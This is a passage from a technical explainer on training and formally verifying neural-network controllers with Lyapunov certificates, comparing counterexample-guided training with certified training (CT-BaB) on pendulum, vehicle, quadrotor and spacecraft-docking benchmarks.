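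Shi and colleagues' success from random weights doesn't settle the question for CEGIS either, because they train on certified bounds over boxes as well as on counterexamples. Their method was also unreliable when Li and colleagues reran it, succeeding in one of five runs on the cart-pole, two of five on the pendulum with the tighter limit, and four of five on the planar quadrotor. Yang and colleagues' method succeeded in all five runs on that quadrotor, but its certified ROA was about a twentieth the size of the one from Shi and colleagues' method.

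## Why are CEGIS-trained controllers often hard to verify?

Even when CEGIS finds a controller and Lyapunov function that satisfy the stability condition everywhere, a verifier may need hours to prove it. The time depends on how the networks compute their outputs as well as on what those outputs are. For example, the *Relusplitter* benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is based on a program that makes a neural network harder to verify without changing its output for any input.

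### How a verifier bounds a function over a box

The crude bounds worked out by hand earlier come from interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest possible value of each intermediate result. Take

f(x) = 10x − 10x − 0.1,

which equals −0.1 for every x. On a box from a to a + w, the first 10x is at most 10(a + w) and the second is at least 10a. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, so its upper bound on f is 10w − 0.1. This is zero or less only if w is at most 0.01, so proving f ≤ 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 takes 100 boxes. If we write the same function as x − x − 0.1, boxes can be 0.1 wide and 10 are enough.

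The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving every side of a box gives 4 boxes in two dimensions, 64 in six and 256 in eight. If a function of six variables contains a pair of cancelling terms for each variable, raising the coefficients from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of equal-sized boxes by a million, from about 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹⁶.

α,β-CROWN's linear bounds avoid this particular problem. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, it replaces every nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one that is never below it and one that is never above it.

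Suppose a ReLU neuron's input y lies between −1 and 3. Its output is never above 0.75y + 0.75, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph, and never below αy, for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is loosest at y = 0, where it is 0.75 but the true output is 0. If y lies between 1 and 3, the bounds are exact because the neuron passes its input through unchanged. If y is always negative, they are exact because the output is always 0. A ReLU therefore makes the bounds looser only if its input can change sign within the box.

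The verifier then works backwards from the output. At each operation it substitutes the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative, until it has an upper bound a·x + b in the state variables alone. Over a box, this bound is largest at one of the corners, so its maximum is easy to compute.

For example, when x is between −1 and 3, the linear method bounds ReLU(x) − x above by (0.75x + 0.75) − x = 0.75 − 0.25x. This is at most 1, which is the true maximum, while interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 − (−1) = 4. For 10x − 10x − 0.1, the two linear terms cancel and a single box is enough. Li and colleagues say that one pass of the linear method takes about as long as computing a gradient.

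Products remain a source of error. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the verifier bounds xy above by both x and y, and below by both 0 and x + y − 1. At the center of this square, where xy is 0.25, these bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5. On a square of side w, the error at the center is w²/4, so halving the sides reduces the error to a quarter of its previous value.

A full run of α,β-CROWN begins with a gradient attack. If the attack finds no counterexample, the verifier computes one bound for the whole box, and it starts branch-and-bound only if that bound is inconclusive. Branch-and-bound can split the range of values entering a nonlinear operation inside the network, as *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes. For neural controllers, which have few state variables, Yang and colleagues split the box of states instead. A common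 rule is to cut the side along which the linear bound changes most. A GPU can process tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

### What the training loss leaves out

CEGIS reduces the violation function at single states, but a proof needs an upper bound on that function over whole boxes of states. Shi and colleagues argue that this mismatch is why CEGIS-trained models need so much branch-and-bound. Training removes the counterexamples that an attack can find, so the model passes the first stage of verification, but the counterexample loss does nothing to tighten the certified bounds.

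A verifier can prove the condition on a box only if the error in its bound is smaller than the margin by which the condition holds. The counterexample loss controls neither the error nor the margin.

In the one-parameter example, a small margin keeps interval arithmetic from proving a condition that holds. Both k = 0.6 and k = 0.8 satisfy the condition on the whole box, so both have zero loss at every state, and a learner may stop at either. With k = 0.8, interval arithmetic proves the condition on the box from 0.78 to 1 at the first attempt, because V(F(x)) is at most 0.49 there and 0.81V(x) is at least 0.492. With k = 0.6, it can't prove the condition on any box that ends at x = 1, however narrow, because both sides equal 0.81 at x = 1 and 0.81V(x) is smaller everywhere else in the box.

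The error in the bound can also differ between models that have exactly the same loss. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so the function

c · [ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − t] − 0.1

is −0.1 whatever the value of c. Let t = x₁ + x₂, with both variables between −1 and 1. The linear bounds are exact on any box where t keeps the same sign. On a square of side w centred on the line t = 0, even the best choice of lower lines gives an upper bound of cw/2 − 0.1. The squares along that line can therefore be at most 0.2 wide if c = 1, and at most 0.02 wide if c = 10. The line runs diagonally across the region, so covering it takes 10 squares in the first case and 100 in the second.

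The two versions agree at every state, so no set of counterexamples can distinguish them. But a penalty on weight size, such as the one in Yang and colleagues' loss, favours the smaller c. *Relusplitter* uses the same weakness to make networks harder to verify. It finds neurons whose inputs never change sign, which the verifier can treat exactly, and rewrites the network so that their inputs do change sign.

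CEGIS doesn't always produce controllers that are hard to verify. The learner may stop at one with a comfortable margin, and Li and colleagues say only that the final model "may not be verification-friendly". Whether it is depends on details the counterexample loss doesn't measure.

### Where the margin disappears

Training cannot give a model a large margin near the target, because both sides of the condition are zero at the target. In the one-parameter example with k = 0.8, the margin falls from 0.0077 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.000077 at a distance of 0.01.

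The boxes must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to their distance from the target. With interval arithmetic and k = 0.8, a box that starts at a small x can extend down to about 0.22x, and the next box can cover about the same proportion of the remaining distance. No finite number of these boxes reaches the target, so the proof can finish only if it allows a tolerance or excludes a neighbourhood of the target.

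The number of boxes needed is much larger in higher dimensions. Suppose each box can be as wide as its distance from the target, measured by the largest coordinate. Filling the space between a cube centered on the target and one half as wide then takes 12 boxes in two dimensions and 4,032 in six. Going from a distance of 1 to below 0.005 takes eight such layers, or 96 boxes in two dimensions and about 32,000 in six.

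A model with looser bounds or a smaller margin might need boxes one eighth as wide. Verification would then require about 6,000 boxes in two dimensions, which is still very little work for a GPU, but about 8.5 billion in six. The same training defect can therefore go unnoticed on a pendulum but make a quadrotor very slow to verify.

Rounding errors also make verification harder, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition put a counterexample in a separate category if the network's outputs satisfy the required inequalities only to within 0.0001. In the one-parameter example with k = 0.8, the margin is smaller than 0.0001 at every state within about 0.011 of the target.

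The edge of the certified ROA can also be hard to verify. A box that crosses the edge contains some states where V is below ρ, so the verifier has to show that V falls by enough throughout the box, even at states outside the certified ROA, where the stability condition does not require V to fall. If V doesn't fall there, the verifier has to keep splitting the box.

Yang and colleagues' final search for the largest possible ρ can make these boxes harder to verify, because the condition may hold by only a small margin at some states near the edge of the final region.

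The Lyapunov problems in the verification competition avoid part of this work because they cover a ring where V has a positive lower bound, which excludes the states closest to the target. A tool's speed on these problems therefore doesn't show how long a complete stability proof would take.

### How long training and verification take

Shi and colleagues measured training time by running Yang and colleagues' released code, and compared it with the time α,β-CROWN took to verify the models.

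| System | State variables | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 minutes | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours |

Training takes about the same time for every system, because the time per gradient step hardly depends on the number of state variables. Verification takes a fifteenth as long as training for the ordinary pendulum, but 71 times as long for the quadrotor with lidar. The verifier's start-up time probably makes up much of the shortest verification times, as it did for the pendulum model from Wu and colleagues' code. If so, the computation time grows even faster than the total times in the table.

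The difficulty does not come from larger networks. The ordinary pendulum's controller has four hidden layers of eight neurons, and its Lyapunov function is a network with hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8. The quadrotor controllers have two hidden layers of eight neurons, and their Lyapunov functions are quadratic. The lidar version adds an observer, which also has two hidden layers of eight.

### How much does the number of state variables explain?

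The number of state variables explains part of the verification time, since each one adds another dimension to split. Other differences between the systems must matter too, because the times do not follow a simple exponential curve. Verification takes about 3 times as long with four variables as with two, 42 times as long with six as with four, and 8 times as long with eight as with six.

One reason is the plant's dynamics. The pendulum's equations of motion only add the controller's torque to the other terms. The quadrotor's sideways acceleration is −sin θ · (u₁ + u₂)/m, where u₁ and u₂ are its two thrusts, so the verifier has to bound the product of a sine and a network's output. The quadratic V then squares the resulting velocity and multiplies it by other state variables. Each of these products adds some error to the bound. The lidar version also computes distances to the ground by dividing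 by a cosine.

The time step also differs, at 0.05 seconds for the ordinary pendulum and path tracking but 0.01 for both quadrotors and the angle-only pendulum. If a system settles equally fast at both time steps, V falls only about a fifth as much in each shorter step, which reduces the margin, while the error from bounding the squares in V hardly changes. That error is proportional to the square of a box's width, so a rough calculation suggests that boxes would have to be narrower by a factor of √5, which in six dimensions means about 125 times as many boxes. The shorter time step could therefore account for a substantial part of the jump from the ordinary pendulum to the quadrotor, although nobody has tested this separately.

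Verification also gets harder as the number of variables grows, because the certified ROA fills less of the box. It fills about 41 per cent for the ordinary pendulum, but only about seven millionths for the quadrotor with lidar, by Shi and colleagues' estimate of its volume. The region need not be extremely narrow, since a cube 23 per cent as wide as the box in each of eight directions would have the same share. But the verifier has to show that V is at least ρ over much of the remaining volume. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller box with a relatively large certified ROA is easier to verify.

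The best evidence that training affects how hard a controller is to verify comes from two controllers for the same six-variable quadrotor. α,β-CROWN took 1.1 hours to verify Yang and colleagues' controller, but only 144 seconds to verify Shi and colleagues', which used networks of the same size but was trained on certified bounds. The number of variables can't explain that difference, but it still limits what better training can achieve, because α,β-CROWN could not verify Shi and colleagues' eight-variable model within 12 hours when it started from the whole box.

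Verifiers can also handle problems with far more inputs if each proof covers a small enough region. The competition report gives results for an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. α,β-CROWN proved for 66 per cent of 10,000 test images that no small change could alter the network's correct answer, and it ran out of time on 6.6 per cent. The network had been trained to make such proofs possible, and each proof allowed the colour values to change by less than 1 per cent of their full range.

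## Which changes inside the loop make the result easier to verify?

Researchers have tried to make CEGIS-trained models easier to verify by changing the stability condition, the form of the certificate, the training states and the size of the networks. They usually made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. Three of the changes below have been directly compared with and without the change: weakening the stability condition, fixing some of the certificate's values in advance, and dividing the task between several certificates. These comparisons measure the size of the certified region or whether the loop finishes, rather than how long the final proof takes.

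### Requiring a decrease only where it matters

Yang and colleagues relaxed the older stability condition in two ways. The Lyapunov function V has to decrease only where it is below ρ, and the certified region may reach the edges of the box as long as the next state stays inside the box. In their toy example, V decreases everywhere in the box, so the second change alone enlarges the certified region from the unit disc to the full square.

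The weaker condition also gives the verifier a second way to clear a box. A box now passes if the lower bound on V is at least ρ, and computing that bound involves neither the plant nor the controller. In the toy example, V is the squared distance from the origin. If ρ were 1, any box in which both coordinates stay above 0.71 would pass immediately, because V is at least 1.008 there.

For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues applied both conditions to the same networks, which they had trained with Wu and colleagues' code. The newer condition certified a larger region for both the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle. For the two planar quadrotors, they also compared the conditions during training. Training with the older condition produced nothing to verify. With the newer one, training for the quadrotor with lidar quickly reached a point where a gradient attack found no violations. The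 condition is therefore the best-tested of their changes, although they don't report how long the same verifier takes on the same model under each condition.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with other training methods is less controlled. On the pendulum and the vehicle, their certified ROA contained the regions from all three earlier methods they compared. But Chang, Roohi and Gao's pendulum region had to fit inside a disc of radius 6, with an area of about 113, while Yang and colleagues used a box with an area of 576. Of the earlier methods, only Wu and colleagues' used the same box.

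### Building conditions into the certificate

Training is simpler if part of the certificate's definition holds whatever the weights are. Chang, Roohi and Gao's network for V can output negative values, so dReal has to check the sign of V as well as its decrease. Yang and colleagues avoid this with one of two formulas. The neural version is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, x* is the target, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive constant, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The quadratic version is

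V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*).

The quadratic and neural versions are both zero at the target. With z = x − x*, the quadratic version equals ε‖z‖² + ‖Rz‖², which is positive unless z is zero. The matrix εI + RᵀR therefore never maps a nonzero z to zero, so the neural version is also positive unless z is zero. Yang and colleagues did not train a model without this construction, so its separate effect is unknown.

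The neural formula has a sharp corner at the target, which helps explain why they also changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts there. In the one-parameter example with k = 0.8, requiring V = |x| to fall by 10 per cent is equivalent to the earlier requirement that x² fall by 19 per cent. Between 0 and 1, 0.5x³ is at most 0.5x, so the next state is at most 0.7x, which is within the 0.9x limit. Linear bounds therefore prove the condition on this whole half of the box in one step, including at the target.

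If the target is in the interior of the box, however, any straight line above |F(x)| must be positive at both ends of the box and therefore at the target, where a straight line below |x| can be at most zero. The bound is then positive however small the box is, and only a cut exactly at the target helps. Repeated halving doesn't always produce that cut. For example, starting from a box between −1 and 2, it cuts at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never at the target, 0.

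This advantage is smaller in practice. With V = x², the linear bound stays slightly positive even after a split at the target. With several state variables, the next state's coordinates can change sign inside a box that only touches the target, so the verifier still needs a tolerance. Halving a box centred on the target also splits it there without any special rule. Yang and colleagues report no timings for the ordinary splitting rule.

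### Fixing the certificate's value in advance

The clearest test of building in a condition uses a different kind of certificate. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a controller to dock one spacecraft with another. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches. The goal is a square 0.7 metres wide around the other spacecraft.

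Their certificate V has to satisfy three conditions, for two thresholds β < α and a small ε > 0:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- At any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

A trajectory that starts with V at or below β therefore cannot reach an unsafe state before it docks. V has a lower bound, so it cannot keep falling forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal.

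Mandal and colleagues simplify training with a filter, a short piece of code around the network. It sets V to −10 at every goal state and 1.2 at every unsafe state, and uses the network's output everywhere else. With α = 1.00001, the condition on unsafe states then holds automatically. A step into the goal also passes automatically, so the network does not have to learn low values for goal states. The filter requires goal and unsafe regions with simple descriptions, so they replaced the original circular goal with a square and approximated the curved speed limit with linear inequalities.

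They ran the CEGIS loop five times for each of five starting regions, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Without the filter, only one of the 25 runs produced a verified certificate, for the smallest region. With the filter, all five runs succeeded for the region extending up to 2 metres from the target in each direction, taking 1.9 hours on average.

### Dividing the task between several certificates

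The filtered method also failed on larger starting regions, so Mandal and colleagues divided the task into stages. They first train a controller and certificate for a small region around the goal. The next controller starts further out and must reach a state that the first certificate already covers. Each later stage extends the region in the same way. The spacecraft uses the controller for its current stage until it reaches the region covered by the next stage inward.

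The table gives the number of successful runs out of five. For composed runs, it counts successes in the outermost stage, once the inner stages are complete.

| Starting positions, each direction | No filter | Filter | Filter, several stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 m | 0 | 5 | not needed |
| up to 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| up to 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| up to 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With five stages, the researchers covered positions up to 11 metres away and again succeeded five times out of five. They report a time of about 5.7 hours, but this counts only the fastest of five runs at each stage. Using an average run for the last stage raises the total to about 7.7 hours, which still counts only the fastest run at each earlier stage.

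Dividing the task into stages makes each proof smaller, because the certificate has to decrease only on the part of the region that the previous certificate doesn't cover. From the second stage on, however, the verifier has to handle the previous certificate as well as the current controller and certificate. The spacecraft also has to store all the controllers and evaluate certificates to know when to switch. Someone has to choose the stages, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general rule for this to future work.

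The result is also easier to achieve than a stability proof for a drone. The plant equations are linear, so the verifier, Marabou, doesn't have to bound sines or products. The certificate guarantees that the spacecraft reaches the goal, but not that it stays there. It also gives no useful time limit, because ε is only one ten-millionth, so V could in principle take ten million steps to fall by 1.

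### Choosing which states to train on

Like Abate and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues add several states close to each counterexample to avoid overfitting. They also reduce the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 after the first round, so that new counterexamples adjust the networks without erasing earlier learning. They used the same loop in all their runs, and 24 of the 25 runs without a filter failed. Sampling nearby states was therefore not enough for this task, and nobody has measured how much it contributed to the successful runs.

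*Hyperlyve* represents V as a ReLU network, which divides the box into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one. The verifier checks every region separately and can return a counterexample from each one that fails. On one small example, it finds violations in 10 of 16 regions, so the learner gets information about most of the box in a single round.

Before training on a state where V fails to decrease, the program replaces it with the worst violation nearby. In the never-ending run described earlier, this would have moved the first counterexample from x = 0.6 to x = 1, and the loop would have ended one round later. Random neighbours would have helped less, because they would almost never include x = 1. But in other problems the worst state may be less informative, and training on it alone could cause overfitting. *Hyperlyve* therefore keeps its old counterexamples and adds new, evenly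 spread samples in every round.

Its loss also gives some weight to states that already satisfy the condition but only just. It replaces the usual [t]₊ with

log(1 + e^(8t)) / 8,

where t is positive if the condition fails. A state exactly at the limit, t = 0, still contributes about 0.087 to the loss, while one with a margin of 0.5 contributes only 0.002. This encourages a margin without requiring a fixed one. The paper doesn't report results without the smoother loss or without moving the counterexamples, so it is unclear how much either one helps.

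### Limiting how sharply the functions change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K ‖x − y‖

at all states x and y. In other words, the function's value never changes by more than K per unit of distance. This gives a simple bound on a box. If m is the centre and r is the distance from the centre to a corner, then f is at most f(m) + Kr everywhere in the box. A smaller K allows larger boxes.

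*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves a limit on the number of boxes that a verifier using this bound needs. For a system with n state variables and a tolerance δ, the limit is proportional to (K/δ)ⁿ, so halving K divides it by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. This is a worst-case limit for one simple kind of bound, and α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are usually tighter.

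Yang and colleagues try to lower the Lipschitz constants indirectly by penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an L1 penalty). Each layer of a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by some maximum factor, and the product of these factors is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. Smaller weights lower the product. They can also tighten the verifier's bounds when the function doesn't change, as in the earlier example where a larger c made the same function harder to verify.

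Smaller weights do not always make a proof easier. Dividing V by 10 cuts its Lipschitz constant to a tenth, but it also cuts the margin by which V satisfies the condition to a tenth, so the boxes can be no larger than before. With a fixed tolerance the verifier may finish sooner, but only because the tolerance is now ten times as large relative to V. The penalty therefore helps only if it changes the shape of V, simplifies the network that computes V, or makes the controller gentler.

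Making the controller gentler can also remove the margin by which it satisfies the condition. In the one-parameter example, suppose D contains x = 0.2 and x = 1, and the loss includes a penalty of c₂|k|. Without the penalty, training can stop at any k from 0.6 to 1.92. With a small penalty, the loss is lowest at exactly k = 0.6, where crude interval bounds cannot prove the condition near x = 1. If c₂ is above 1.8, the k that minimizes the loss is less than 0.6, and the controller no longer satisfies the condition. A weight penalty therefore works better with a loss that also penalizes small margins.

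Yang and colleagues give no results without the penalty or with different penalty strengths, so we cannot tell from their models' verification times whether the penalty helped, or by how much.

Wei and colleagues use a stricter method, building networks that cannot exceed a chosen Lipschitz constant. One way is to divide each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, then scale the whole network to the chosen limit. They can also use this limit to bound the network's curvature. Their verifier can then use the slope at the centre of a box, with an error that shrinks with the square of the box's width rather than in proportion to it.

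Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these networks can represent fewer functions than unrestricted ones. They argue that the Lipschitz limit matters less for V, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another valid one. A controller cannot be rescaled freely in this way. In the one-parameter example, the controller u = −kx has Lipschitz constant k, so any limit below 0.6 would exclude every correct controller. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest larger limits for controllers. They start from an LQR solution, train on a fixed sample and verify afterwards, so their work shows how to build such networks but doesn't test them in a CEGIS loop.

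### Using smaller and simpler networks

Smaller networks are easier to verify because the verifier has fewer neurons to bound. The controller that Yang and colleagues trained for the six-variable quadrotor has two hidden layers of eight neurons each and two outputs, for a total of 146 weights and biases. With 200 neurons in each hidden layer, it would have about 42,000.

Mandal and colleagues tested how much worse small controllers perform. Before any CEGIS, they trained spacecraft controllers of different sizes by reinforcement learning and simulated each one from 4,000 starting states.

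| Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Runs that docked | Runs that stayed safe | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 1,821 |
| 8 | 100% | 11% | 389 |
| 16 | 100% | 30% | 50 |
| 32 | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 200 | 100% | 92% | 51 |

Controllers with four neurons per layer did not dock reliably, and those with eight docked reliably but slowly. Adding neurons beyond 16 per layer barely changed the docking time. Safety showed no clear pattern as the layers grew, and the smallest controller may have stayed safe mainly because it moved slowly.

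The earlier training seems to be at least part of the reason for the low safety scores in the middle of the table, so the scores do not prove that those networks were too small. After these tests, the researchers chose controllers with 20 neurons per layer, the smallest with which their CEGIS loop finished in a reasonable time. The loop produced versions that provably dock without breaking the speed limit, although each one only had to cover its own stage. Below some size, training becomes the bottleneck instead of verification.

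V can be simpler too. Yang and colleagues used a neural V for the two systems with two state variables and a quadratic V in their main experiments on all the larger systems. They say that quadratic functions are often easier to train, but neural ones can represent more shapes. The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids unless the edges of the box cut them off. An ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills at most 79 per cent of it in two dimensions and only 8 per cent in six, so using a quadratic V can leave out a larger share of the box as the number of variables grows.

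Yang and colleagues trained both a quadratic and a neural V for a pendulum with only its angle measured and a torque limit of 1.36 times mgl. They used angles up to 0.7π from upright for the quadratic version and up to π for the neural one, with the other three variables scaled to match, so the neural version's box had about four times the volume. They compare the shapes of the certified regions but not the verification times, so it is unclear how much verification time the quadratic V saved for the quadrotor.

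*Hyperlyve* also simplifies its networks by fixing the offset of every neuron in the first hidden layer at zero, so each neuron switches on or off along a line through the target. In two dimensions, eight such lines divide the plane into 16 regions, whereas eight lines in general position create 37. The target also becomes a corner of the surrounding regions, which V needs in order to be zero there and positive on all sides. The paper reports that this made training faster and more reliable than fixing the offsets of only a few neurons, but it gives no figures.

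This restriction also limits the shape of V. With a single hidden layer, doubling a state's distance from the target doubles V, so all sublevel sets have the same shape and differ only in size. Deeper layers can remove this limitation, since only the first layer has fixed offsets.

How hard the problem is depends on the plant and controller as well as the number of regions in V. *Hyperlyve* took 43 seconds to find and certify a V with 10,868 regions for the Lorenz system, which has three state variables and simple polynomial equations. For a two-link robot arm with four state variables, it needed only 3,010 regions but took 3,194 seconds. The arm has a controller with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, and its equations contain sines, cosines and a matrix inverse. The verifier must bound all of these even when V is small, so shrinking V helps less when the plant and controller are the harder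 part.

### Are these changes enough?

In their 2026 tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues accept that such heuristics can improve CEGIS, but write that training a verifier-friendly model with CEGIS alone "remains a challenge". Yang and colleagues' verification times support this. Their models combine the weaker condition, the weight penalty, a V that is positive by construction, very small networks and a splitting rule adapted to the target, but α,β-CROWN still needed hours to verify the quadrotors.

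But these times show only how one combination performed. Nobody has varied its parts separately and measured verification time, so a stronger weight penalty or a loss that requires a margin might have made the same quadrotor much faster to verify. The tutorial's only figure is for the planar quadrotor, where a model from certified training, which minimises the verifier's bounds, was five times faster to verify than a CEGIS-trained one. The tutorial doesn't report how much effort went into tuning the CEGIS model. It also shares authors with Shi and colleagues' paper on certified training, so an independent comparison would be useful.

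*Hyperlyve* shows that a CEGIS-trained certificate can be quick to verify even for a system with many state variables. It took 77 seconds to find and certify a V with three hidden layers of eight neurons for a model of an epidemic in ten connected groups. That system has polynomial equations and no controller, so the loop only had to train V. The tutorial's judgement is therefore most convincing for the harder task of training a controller and V together for a nonlinear plant with six or more state variables. Small weights, small networks and better counterexamples may all help there, but they affect the verifier's bounds only indirectly, so improving them doesn't necessarily make the proof easier.

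## Does training on the verifier's own bounds work better?

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. A CEGIS learner reduces the violation function at single states, while certified training reduces a certified upper bound on that function over a whole box of states. The verifier later has to bring this same bound down to zero. Researchers developed the idea around 2018 to make image classifiers provably robust to small changes to the image. In November 2024, Shi and colleagues adapted it to neural controllers in a method called CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound), and they published a revised version in June 2026. They believe it is the first certified training method for Lyapunov-stable control.

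### Following a bound downhill

A solver such as dReal returns either a proof or a state, and neither gives the learner a direction in which to move the weights. A linear bound does. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the verifier computes it with standard operations such as matrix multiplication, so the bound a·x + b has coefficients that depend on the weights w in a differentiable way. If a box has centre m and half-width rᵢ along the i-th state variable, the largest value of the bound on that box is

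U(w) = a(w)·m + Σ |aᵢ(w)| rᵢ + b(w).

Ordinary training software can differentiate U with respect to every weight, just as it differentiates any other loss.

The one-parameter example shows what this adds. With k = 0.6 the condition holds at every state, so a CEGIS learner has nothing left to correct, yet interval arithmetic cannot prove it near x = 1. On the box from 0.78 to 1, the interval bound on V(F(x)) − 0.81V(x) is

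(1.5 − k)² − 0.493

for any k up to 1.3. At k = 0.6 the bound is 0.317, and it falls by 1.8 per unit increase in k. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore moves k to 0.78 and then to about 0.92, where the bound is −0.16 and the proof succeeds at the first attempt.

Training on a certified loss can also simplify a network without changing the function it computes. In the earlier example of two cancelling ReLU neurons multiplied by a constant c, no counterexample could reveal the value of c. But the certified bound rises with c on a square where the neurons change sign, so training on the bound reduces c.

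However, if the boxes are too large, there may be no controller that satisfies a certified loss. On the box from 0.1 to 1, interval arithmetic cannot prove the condition for any k, although every k from 0.6 to 1.9 is correct there. If the box is split at 0.55, any k between about 1.01 and 1.17 passes on both halves. Smaller boxes widen this range further, towards the full set of correct values. Large boxes therefore push the learner towards controllers with a comfortable margin, as long as some controller can still pass.

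A bound computed over the whole region of interest at once would be extremely loose, so CT-BaB splits the region during training. Image classifiers don't have this problem because each proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one image.

### How CT-BaB trains

The method starts from random weights and runs as follows.

1. Cut the region of interest into a grid of boxes whose sides are no longer than a chosen length.
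2. Compute a certified bound for each box and adjust the weights to reduce the bounds that are still positive.
3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every unproved box in half and put the two halves in its place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bounds prove nearly all the boxes, then run α,β-CROWN on the finished model.

The learner processes 30,000 boxes at a time, and Shi and colleagues choose a grid that starts with roughly that many. The pendulum starts with 58,080 boxes, or about 240 slices per variable. The six-variable quadrotor starts with 46,336, or only about six slices per variable, so its initial bounds are much looser.

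For n boxes, the loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ( [Uⱼ + ε]₊ + λ [Aⱼ + ε]₊ ) + L_ROA,

where Uⱼ is the certified bound on the violation function in box j and Aⱼ is the largest violation that a gradient attack finds in the same box. Both ε and λ are 0.0001. The small constant ε is meant to give a margin, but inside the sublevel set the violation function, as the paper defines it, never falls below zero, so ε cannot reward a larger decrease in V there. Any extra margin has to come from the looseness of the bounds, as it did when the bound pushed k past 0.6.

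L_ROA, the term described earlier, keeps the certified region from shrinking. Shi and colleagues call it necessary because training could otherwise easily reduce the certified loss by raising V almost everywhere.

The controller could make the decrease condition seem to hold by sending a state out of the region of interest to a place where V happens to be small. In the first version of the paper, Shi and colleagues prevent this by treating V as slightly more than ρ at any next state outside the region.

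For most of the calculation, CT-BaB uses the same linear bounds as the final verifier. It uses interval arithmetic only to bound the hidden neurons' inputs, because this is faster and may make the loss easier to minimise.

### Where to cut

CT-BaB tries cutting an unproved box along each state variable. It computes the loss for the two halves that each cut would produce and keeps the cut with the lowest total. For the six-variable quadrotor, it compares six possible cuts and bounds twelve new boxes. α,β-CROWN's usual rules are quicker because they choose a variable without first computing these losses.

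Shi and colleagues report that the extra work adds little to the training time, because a GPU can test many cuts at once and most boxes soon need no more splitting. If later updates to the weights undo the proof for a box, the program splits that box again. In the 2024 experiments, the program split boxes most where at least one state variable was near its target value. This fits the earlier explanation that the margin disappears as V approaches zero.

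The boxes cover the whole region throughout training, so a violation anywhere makes the bound for its box positive. In CEGIS, a violation affects training only after a search finds it.

### Handing the boxes to the verifier

When training ends, linear bounds alone prove between 94.0 and 99.9993 per cent of the boxes, depending on the system. α,β-CROWN has to split the rest further. By default it would start from the whole region and probably split it differently, so Shi and colleagues modified it to start from the training boxes.

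Loading the boxes does not weaken the proof, because the verifier still has to prove the condition on each one. But the boxes must cover the entire region of interest. Leaving a gap would be the kind of mistake that invalidated Wu and colleagues' drone result.

### Faster proofs of larger regions

The table compares CT-BaB with the models that Yang and colleagues trained by CEGIS. Both methods used the same network architectures and regions of interest. The first verification time for CT-BaB is for starting from the whole region, and the second is for starting from the loaded boxes.

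| System | CEGIS, time | CT-BaB, whole region | CT-BaB, boxes loaded | CEGIS, ROA | CT-BaB, ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, limit 8.15 mgl | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Pendulum, limit 1.02 mgl | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Path tracking, looser limit | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Path tracking, tighter limit | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 |
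| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s | 3.3 | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB certified a larger region of attraction on every system. Its region is 16 times larger by volume on the ordinary quadrotor and 164 times larger on the one with lidar. The first system has six dimensions and the second has eight, so the regions are about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide in each dimension. Even CT-BaB's lidar region fills only about 0.1 per cent of its box. Shi and colleagues estimated the volumes by counting the grid points inside each certified region.

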